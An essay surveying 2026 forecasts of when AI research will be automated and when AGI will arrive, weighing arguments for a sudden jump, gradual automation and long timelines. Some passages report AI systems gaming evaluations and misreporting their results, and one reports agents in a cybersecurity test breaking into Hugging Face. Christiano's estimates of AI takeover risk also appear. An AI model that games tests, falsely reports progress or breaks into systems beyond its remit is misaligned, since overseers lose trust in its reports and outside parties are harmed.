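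The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. At that point Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, everyone who worked on the forecast thought 2027 likely.

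METR's report on Anthropic was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. That put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the project had graded other events as running behind the scenario. The figure also contradicted the lower estimate of early speed-ups that had led them, a year before, to forecast later dates. They consider multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 a much bigger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so a gain in labour alone usually produces a smaller gain in progress.

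The forecast of about 2027 draws on three projections. Even if AI gives no further help, a straight-line projection of research taste reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is handled. Projecting the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Projecting staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, though staff may overestimate.

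The project's full model gives the earliest date, February 2027, which is also the least reliable. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate and took the median of the rest. But when something happens that a model gave so low a probability, the model may be wrong, and discarding most of its output does not fix it. The forecasters accept that the model was wrong but could not establish why.

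The routes are not independent either, because most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. That would be within the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected before the report, which was a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

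### What each forecaster expects

The forecasts below concern different milestones, and some assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
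| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can train its own successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
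| Anthropic, citing Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

Christiano gave his one-in-three estimate in an interview with Patel, which Zvi quotes at length. He said two developments from the previous two months had changed his mind: how well AI did at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report. He added that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress than occurred.

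In the lectures, Christiano says there is a "high risk" that AI will take over within three years. He means that AI would make the decisions that matter and people could no more stop it than one person could stop the American army. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. He thinks the risk in the coming year is closer to 10% than to 1%. These numbers are judgements, since he says no model or set of past cases supports them.

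Patel made both forecasts in an essay of 13 November. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his forecast for 2030, and Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes his forecast for AI research. Patel used to be a prominent doubter. According to Transformer, he suspected AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work to master each field. He still thinks current models' inability to learn on the job holds them back, but he now expects automated research to solve that problem.

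Clark bases his estimate on several kinds of evidence. According to *Recursive self-improvement*, tomwong001's notes on his essay, these include time horizons, tests of how well AI systems program, reproduce published research and train other models, and cases of AI systems managing other AI systems. His milestone is less demanding than the others, since an AI could train its successor unaided without the successor being much better.

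Anthropic's forecast, which the company gave to the White House as official advice, has the earliest deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of it. The forecast's definition covers biology and engineering as well as mathematics, where AI has come closest to meeting it. Todd's comparison of company leaders' promises with what happened suggests that if the forecast is wrong, it may not be wrong by much.

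Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano all changed their minds in the same month, but they were reacting to the same report, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, so readers cannot fully check the estimate that all three were interpreting. The article also found that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

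### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Patel expects a sudden change mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, according to Patel, OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the kind of mathematics that AI excels at, because persistence can uncover many easy gains that people have missed.

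Mathematics suits AI because a correct answer is easier to check than to find. A company can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train the next model on them. The checks can handle work that no person could read. Zvi reported in *AI #196* in November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

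AI research has checks too. The main example in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is a model's loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts writing that was not in its training data. Researchers can change the training method, train again and see whether the loss falls. But testing a method this way takes much more compute than checking a proof, because it requires training a model, and a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. AI research could therefore advance more slowly than mathematics even if its measures are as clear.

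Jim, a reader, told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the ability Patel described. Patel largely agrees about the present. He thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. His forecast requires AI to be excellent at only one narrow job, improving AI, because that also makes it better at other jobs.

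This answers Jim, but it makes the experience of AI researchers more important, because they should be the first to notice if AI is about to take over their work. The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. METR found a large speed-up at Anthropic. But Naam reports that at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

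Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on the social network X, arguing that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. Once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about, and an AI may find ways to score well without doing the task. Designing measures that resist this takes data and expertise, so she thought Patel had taken the hard part for granted.

Patel replied with a list of tests that he thinks would capture general intelligence. One could measure how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how soon an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 works out general relativity. Researchers can make gradual progress on held-out loss and unseen games, but not on the relativity test, because almost every system would fail it. Even a brilliant mind might fail it, since Einstein relied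 on discoveries made after 1700, including Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

Christiano expects superintelligence even sooner than Patel does, but his lectures support Wu's objection. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An automated researcher that cheated this way might report improvements that were not real. If people caught the false reports, the loop would slow. If they did not, the company might hand over its research to a system it had misjudged, which is what Christiano fears.

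Patel's better reply is that methods developed for narrow tasks have worked more broadly. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those methods spread too. A real advance in learning should therefore show up on many measures at once, which makes it harder to fake. However, a model built with these methods can tackle a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit a video. So far, even general methods have needed suitable data for each skill.

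### Whether a shortage of data would slow the loop

To find out what kind of data progress requires, Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Han compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, and found that better data explained more of the progress in *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The datasets had improved mainly because researchers had learned to filter text better and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning specialists can do both without knowing much about other fields, so an AI that matched those specialists could do them too, even though it could not invent facts about the world.

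The study is less informative about later stages of training, in which models practise tasks in simulated environments and receive rewards for success. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits the work. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, he needs people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, which suggests that their own researchers cannot produce everything they need.

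Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, extends the objection to AI research itself. A good researcher has to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run computing clusters the size of small cities. People learn much of this by doing it, and nobody has written it down, so an AI that learned faster would still have no records of it to learn from.

Reed imagines the chipmaker TSMC equipping every employee with a camera and having them narrate their work. He thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing entirely new ways for AI to learn, the advance that Davidson expects to make the shortage unimportant.

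The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI can learn to learn efficiently in fields where data is plentiful, then carry that ability into fields where it is scarce. Davidson thinks it can, and that companies will pay for whatever data is missing. Brains show that such learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. Reed's objection is strong against the forecasts for 2027. It gives much less support to doubts that AI will disrupt life by 2046, because Reed expects these frictions to lengthen the takeoff by several years, which would put superintelligence in the early 2030s.

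## The case for broad automation by the 2040s without a sudden jump

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes objections like Reed's much further. He expects machines to take over human work, but doubts that an AI company can achieve this just by having AI improve itself on the company's existing chips. He thinks the world will also have to build far more chips, gather far more data and use AI across the economy. Patel brought him together with Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

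Erdil's forecast for automation has moved from about 2063 to 2045 and then to 2040. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, he said AI would need 40 years to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo said 4. By April 2025, Erdil's median for AI doing all remote work was 20 years away. The move to 2040 may be larger than it looks, because Patel does not say whether "full automation" includes physical jobs. Kokotajlo's four years ran to 2027, when he still expects superintelligence.

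### Extrapolating from revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, objected that people who expect AGI soon often extrapolate a trend without saying which one. They point out how far AI has come in five years and how little seems to be left, but no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. The share of American income that goes to workers has barely moved, and extending that trend would give a timeline of a century or more.

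Erdil preferred revenue, particularly that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to most companies that build AI data centres. To find the revenue that would match full automation of remote work, he estimated what people earn from remote work now. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or some $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be about $30 trillion. He cut this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

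If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032 or 2033, but Erdil thought a slowdown more likely. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's annualised revenue had also been rising by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He chose a path between exponential and linear growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

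So far, Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than the straight line. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports sales of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July, 106% more than a year before. Annualised, revenue rose by about $198 billion in a year, compared with $80 billion on the straight line. If the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, as in Erdil's slowdown, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 2042. If it keeps doubling every year, it gets there in 2032.

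Both dates assume that AI will cost about as much as the people it replaces. If it did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and even the slowing path would reach that before 2030. Nvidia's sales also reflect what its customers hope to earn later, so sales could be higher than AI's abilities justify.

### Why harder work would cost more

Erdil has a separate reason to think that AI labour will be expensive at first. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. Human brains were under little evolutionary pressure to be good at arithmetic, so computers are billions of times faster at it. They are about a thousand times faster at translation. For longer tasks, such as those done by OpenAI's research agent Deep Research, Erdil put the advantage at less than ten times. He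 expects it to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that requires seeing, acting and keeping track of a long project. Agents already generate a lot of text for each step, which makes them slow and costly.

AI also needs more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Erdil therefore guesses that automating all remote work will initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. He assumes a brain performs about 10¹⁵, so the chips matched about four million brains. Matching eight billion would take 2,000 times as much computing power. If chip prices keep falling at their present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy more than enough in twenty years.

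The date depends heavily on how fast the stock of computing power grows. If the stock doubled every year from the end of 2024, it would match the computing power of all human brains around the end of 2035. Estimates of a brain's computing power are also imprecise, and a tenfold error would move that date by more than three years.

Erdil estimated that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip. The figure was close to world output per person and had not risen since 2023, although the models had become far more capable. He took this to mean that AI was not yet vastly more productive than a typical worker. But competition can hold revenue well below what the work is worth to customers.

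### Why a laboratory could not do it alone

Erdil doubts that AI research will be much easier to automate than other office work. A researcher's job involves more than writing code and interpreting results, and he thinks forecasts of an early intelligence explosion leave out many of the messier parts. Even if AI could do the whole job, he expects experiments to run short of chips and real-world data long before the additional AI researchers made AI many times better.

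Erdil, who helped to estimate the gains from better algorithms at Epoch AI, also argues that most of the important innovations work only with large amounts of compute. Forecasters often assume instead that a better algorithm reduces the compute that every model needs, large or small, by the same factor. If Erdil is right, a company that stopped adding chips might run out of improvements to find, however many automated researchers it had.

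He did not think these arguments very strong. If they are wrong, he considers a software-only explosion about as likely as not. In 2025 he gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. His newer estimate of 10–20% covers only three years, and the explosion he described to Patel, something like ten years of progress in six months, is at least as extreme. He is now considerably less sceptical of a sudden jump, though he still thinks it unlikely.

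Erdil does believe in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Once AI does much of the world's work, the extra output can pay for more chips, power stations and factories, which allow more and better AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said they expected this to make the economy double every year or two. They were then starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in that future but little reason to want it to be decades away.

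### What 2027 could settle

At the end of their discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo made predictions for 2027, which Patel summarises:

- Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.
- Erdil expects AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
- Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

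Erdil's predictions are good tests of whether AI is overcoming the weaknesses he describes. To play a long game it has never seen, an AI must interpret moving images, remember what it has tried and learn as it goes. Folding laundry requires dexterity, which should come late according to Moravec's paradox. If AI fails both tests, even 2040 may be too early for broad automation.

If AI passes both, that will not show Erdil is right about the jump, because Kokotajlo's superintelligence would presumably pass them too. Their disagreement about an explosion within three years is easier to test. Suppose Kokotajlo gives such an explosion a 55% probability and Erdil gives it 15%. An explosion would favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 55/15, or about 3.7. The absence of one would favour Erdil's by 85/45, or about 1.9, so someone who now finds the two views equally credible should then give Erdil's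 a probability of about 65%.

The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought that a 20% chance of such an explosion before 2029 is enough to justify a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty on superintelligence.

### Disruption without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith questions whether an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think. In a post on Noahpinion, he points out that nobody counts AI's rapid rise in mathematics as one. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also thinks robots look achievable with existing kinds of AI.

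Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth growth. Firms usually ignore a technology until it is good enough to pay for itself, then adopt it quickly. He cites Fiszbein and colleagues (2024) on electrification and Bartel (2005) on computer-controlled machines, who found that productivity rose fast in the places that adopted the technology and then levelled off. An industry could therefore change abruptly even if the AI behind the change had improved at a steady rate for years.

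Whether total economic growth would jump depends on when AI becomes good enough for each industry. If law firms, warehouses and hospitals reach that point five years apart, growth may rise only modestly. Electricity and computers each took decades to spread from industry to industry in this way. A single AI system that became good enough for all three in the same year would have a much larger effect, and AGI is by definition good enough for nearly all cognitive work.

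Smith also argues that if AI will explode once it reaches a certain level, halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion from, say, 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that nobody could arrange one. His argument is weakest on the risk of catastrophe, because five extra years would give governments time to notice dangerous systems and respond. A change spread over a decade also leaves more chances to correct mistakes than one that takes six months.

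Erdil's forecast therefore gives little support to the claim that AI will not disrupt human life by about 2046. An economy that doubles every year or two grows by 41–100% a year, far above the 10% that would count as disruption. His median date for full automation is 2040, so he must also think it more likely than not by 2046.

A doubter could still argue that faster growth will come well after automation. In an earlier Epoch AI podcast, Erdil expected American growth to pass 5% a year only in about 2055–2060, ten years or more after his date for the automation of remote work. The same delay after 2040 would put faster growth in the 2050s. That is plausible if only remote work can be automated by 2040, since construction and nursing would still need people, but hard to believe if machines can by then do every job more cheaply than people can.

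Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, gives the doubter better support, although he expects AGI sooner. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents still lacked basic abilities, such as learning continuously from what they do. He also said that, in his experience with self-driving cars, getting a system to work 90% of the time produces a good demonstration, but going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work again, as does going from 99% to 99.9%. He expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies have had for generations. He gave the interview before METR's report on Anthropic.

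### The reply from those who expect a jump

Kokotajlo replies that the trends Erdil extends depend on human researchers. He told Patel that AI was slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to speed up after that. This could happen without any warning in revenue figures, because a company could automate its own research before selling much to anyone else.

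In his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano challenges the idea that AI must first learn from work throughout the economy. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people very little chance of competing with it. If so, a shortage of recordings from factories and offices might delay the automation of those workplaces, but it would not protect people from such a system.

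Erdil also says little about AI that is much faster and cleverer than any person. Technology would surely advance far more slowly if the cleverest people alive were only as able as today's average person and everyone thought fifty times more slowly. Critics of his view infer that faster and cleverer minds would speed it up in the same way. The inference is sound for work that is mainly thinking, but less secure for AI research, where a faster researcher still has to wait for chips to finish an experiment.

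The record of recent forecasts counts somewhat against gradual views. Most of the forecasts of AI progress that Todd checked were too low, and Erdil has brought his median forward twice. Neither fact shows that progress feeds on itself, since rapid spending on chips could also explain why progress was faster than expected. Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who explain Anthropic's recent gains this way, because the company's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' abilities.

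Kokotajlo's reply works only if AI can master research well before other work. Erdil thinks the two are about equally hard. If he is right, the research loop would not start until AI could do most remote jobs. His median forecast for that is still before 2046.

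## The case that AGI is more than twenty years away

Karpathy expects AI to gain its missing abilities within about a decade, but other researchers think those abilities depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. If they are right, trends in revenue or test scores are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because progress with existing methods does not help predict when someone will invent a new one. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, the best-known doubters, make similar arguments but seldom give a date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does give a date, and puts the chance at 0.4%.

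### Marcus on reliability

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks, the learning systems behind ChatGPT, are not enough by themselves. A network learns from examples what a good answer usually looks like, so it may give a plausible but wrong answer to a question unlike those examples. Ordinary computer code can add any two numbers correctly, but someone has to write the rules, and it fails in cases that person did not foresee. Marcus wants systems that combine the two, an approach known as *neurosymbolic AI*.

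He now says that AI companies have been building such systems since late 2023 and will not admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), which describes an interview he gave on 7 November, explains that companies surround a model with conventional software called a *harness*. The harness selects the information the model receives, carries out the model's requests and manages its memory. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code. It had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

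The line count shows little about where the ability comes from, since most harness code handles permissions and tools and contains no knowledge of the task. Even if Marcus is right that hybrids work better, the companies are already building them, so the limits of pure neural networks are no longer a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

His complaint about reliability is harder to answer. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a series of studies in which companies saw little return on their AI spending. Marcus accepts that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars being invested. That forecast is about the next few years of investment, and AGI could still arrive in 2038 even if AI disappoints investors in 2028.

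### LeCun on models of the world

According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, because he considers large language models a dead end. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions, so it can try out a plan before acting. In the same way, a child who has never pushed a glass off a table can still guess what would happen. LeCun also dismissed the dangers of AI in an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

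CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026), a Vietnamese report from December, relays a comparison between the data used to train a large language model and the data a child takes in through sight. A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about three bytes each, these come to 60–90 terabytes, close to all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In that time the optic nerves have carried about two megabytes a second to the brain, or about 115 terabytes in total. The child has therefore taken in as much raw data as the model, and has learned from it about objects, space and cause and effect, which text describes only in part.

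Equal totals do not show that the child's data is as informative. A room looks almost the same from one second to the next, so most of what the eyes send is repetition. Children born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still grow up with normal intelligence, although they learn about objects by handling them. The comparison better supports the modest claim that people learn things by acting that they could not learn by reading.

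LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence. Companies now also train leading models on images and in simulated environments. CafeF mentions that Tom Zahavy at Google DeepMind wants AI to run simulations in virtual worlds to gain an intuition for physics. World models may well be necessary, but that does not mean they will take twenty years to build. LeCun has started a company to try to build them.

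### Scaling, and learning on the job

Many academics share the belief that current approaches lack something needed for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about method, so a researcher who doubts scaling may still expect a new idea to arrive soon. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when machines would do every task was 2042. If the two groups of respondents think alike, many who doubt scaling expect somebody to find the missing ideas by around then. It is also unclear what they would count as scaling, because companies have greatly expanded training by trial and reward on problems with checkable answers since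 2024, and some would call that a new approach.

The most specific gap is that AI does not learn on the job. Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the company normally leaves them fixed afterward. The model can still use the text it is given, and the software around it can save notes for later. But someone who has worked in an office for six months has learned more than she could write down, such as which colleague's figures need checking, and a model that relies on notes starts each day without that kind of knowledge. Changing the weights as the model works is difficult because new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

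### The 2043 calculation

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders at OpenAI. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that had to happen for AGI to arrive by then and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

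| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | Not yet |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | At best in a few fields, such as mathematics |
| AGI does an hour of human work for under $25 | 16% | No AGI exists to price |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Not yet |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | Under way |
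| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | True so far |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | True so far |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | True so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | True so far |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | True so far |

The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.004.

None of the ten conditions has been met yet. The first five are unfinished, and a war or depression could still interfere in the remaining sixteen years. But events since 2023 should raise some of the probabilities, especially those for algorithms and chip production.

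Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define *transformative AGI* as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that industry has already deployed at scale. AI that replaced every driver would fall short, as would a superhuman AI that cost too much to use widely. The definition is therefore much closer to full automation than to AGI, which only has to do cognitive work. Removing the steps about cost, robots and mass production, while keeping the other numbers the same, raises their probability estimate from 0.4% to 9%. They also expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the twenty years, so neither estimate is a forecast that life will go on as before.

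The lowest probability, 16% for cost, depends mainly on their estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years, so AGI would be affordable only if it needed far less computing than a brain. Erdil assumes a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, at least 100,000 times fewer. A single H100 chip performs roughly that many and rents for a few dollars an hour. If Erdil's figure is right, AGI could be cheap enough as soon as its algorithms were as efficient as a brain's.

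Someone who found Erdil's figure convincing might raise the cost step to 80%, which lifts the overall probability to 2%. Also doubling the learning step to 80% makes it 4%, and raising the algorithm step to 90% makes it 6%. If all five technical steps were certain, the overall probability would be only 38%, because the essay gives a 62% chance that a war, regulation or some other event derails progress.

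### Why long chains can mislead

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying many probabilities almost always gives a small number. The product is too low if the forecaster forgets that success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.3⁵, or about 30%. After four successes, the technology is almost certainly easy to develop, so the probability for the fifth step should be 89% instead of 60%.

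Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver reached that figure by dividing the path to the nomination into six stages and giving each about a 50% chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust for earlier successes. They assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world does today. They also argued that some adjustments lower the odds, since a country that saw a rival about to build AGI might go to war. That is a fair reply to the charge that they ignored correlation altogether, but it does not address timing. If the technical steps succeed by 2032, wars and depressions have nine years to interfere instead of twenty. The probabilities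 for the last five steps should therefore be higher if the first five succeed.

The essay's strength is that its numbers can change a great deal without making transformative AGI by 2043 likely. But its estimate of 0.4% is much too precise, because a single disputed figure about the brain can change the answer fivefold.

### What the tests have settled

The best measure of how long AI can work without going wrong is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. Horizons may have kept growing since then, but this test set can no longer show by how much.

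Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee. At 80% success, Todd gives a horizon of only 3 hours in April 2026. In a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Under that model, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success implies one of about 14 minutes at 99%. This estimate fits Marcus's complaint about reliability, since an assistant that people can trust for only 14 minutes needs constant supervision.

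The same model gives a rough estimate of how long unreliability might remain a problem. The UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. If the 99% horizon doubles at the same rate, it will grow from 14 minutes to a working day in under two years and to a working month in a little over three. Even if each doubling took three times as long, the horizon would reach a working month in about ten years, so unreliability could delay AGI until 2046 only if progress slowed even more than that.

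AI scores on tests of unfamiliar problems have also risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading AI models. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

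The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the claim that these models can only repeat patterns from their training. The gap between the two September scores supports Marcus, because the same model did far better with different software around it. But the gap does not support the view that AGI is far off, since companies can improve software as well as models.

High scores can still exaggerate general ability. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in models' training data. Models also game evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in showed considerable skill, but an employer could not safely let such an agent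 work unsupervised.

### The mathematical results

Mathematics is the best test for abilities that memorisation and gaming cannot explain, because the answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in the training data. Todd had expected AI to do better on hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, than on problems that require new insight. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

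In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released more than 700 further results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes these announcements. Outsiders have checked the results to very different degrees. HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* covers the state of the Navier–Stokes proof, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* covers the October results.

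| Result (2026) | Who has checked it |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, September | Mathematicians think it appears correct but have not fully vetted it |
| More than 700 results, OpenAI, October | Many come with computer-checkable proofs; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November | Understanding AI reports only the announcement |
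| Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude, November | The Lean and Mathlib communities, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT |
| Generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, Alpöge and Claude, November | Sutherland |

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Sutherland found that the proof relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

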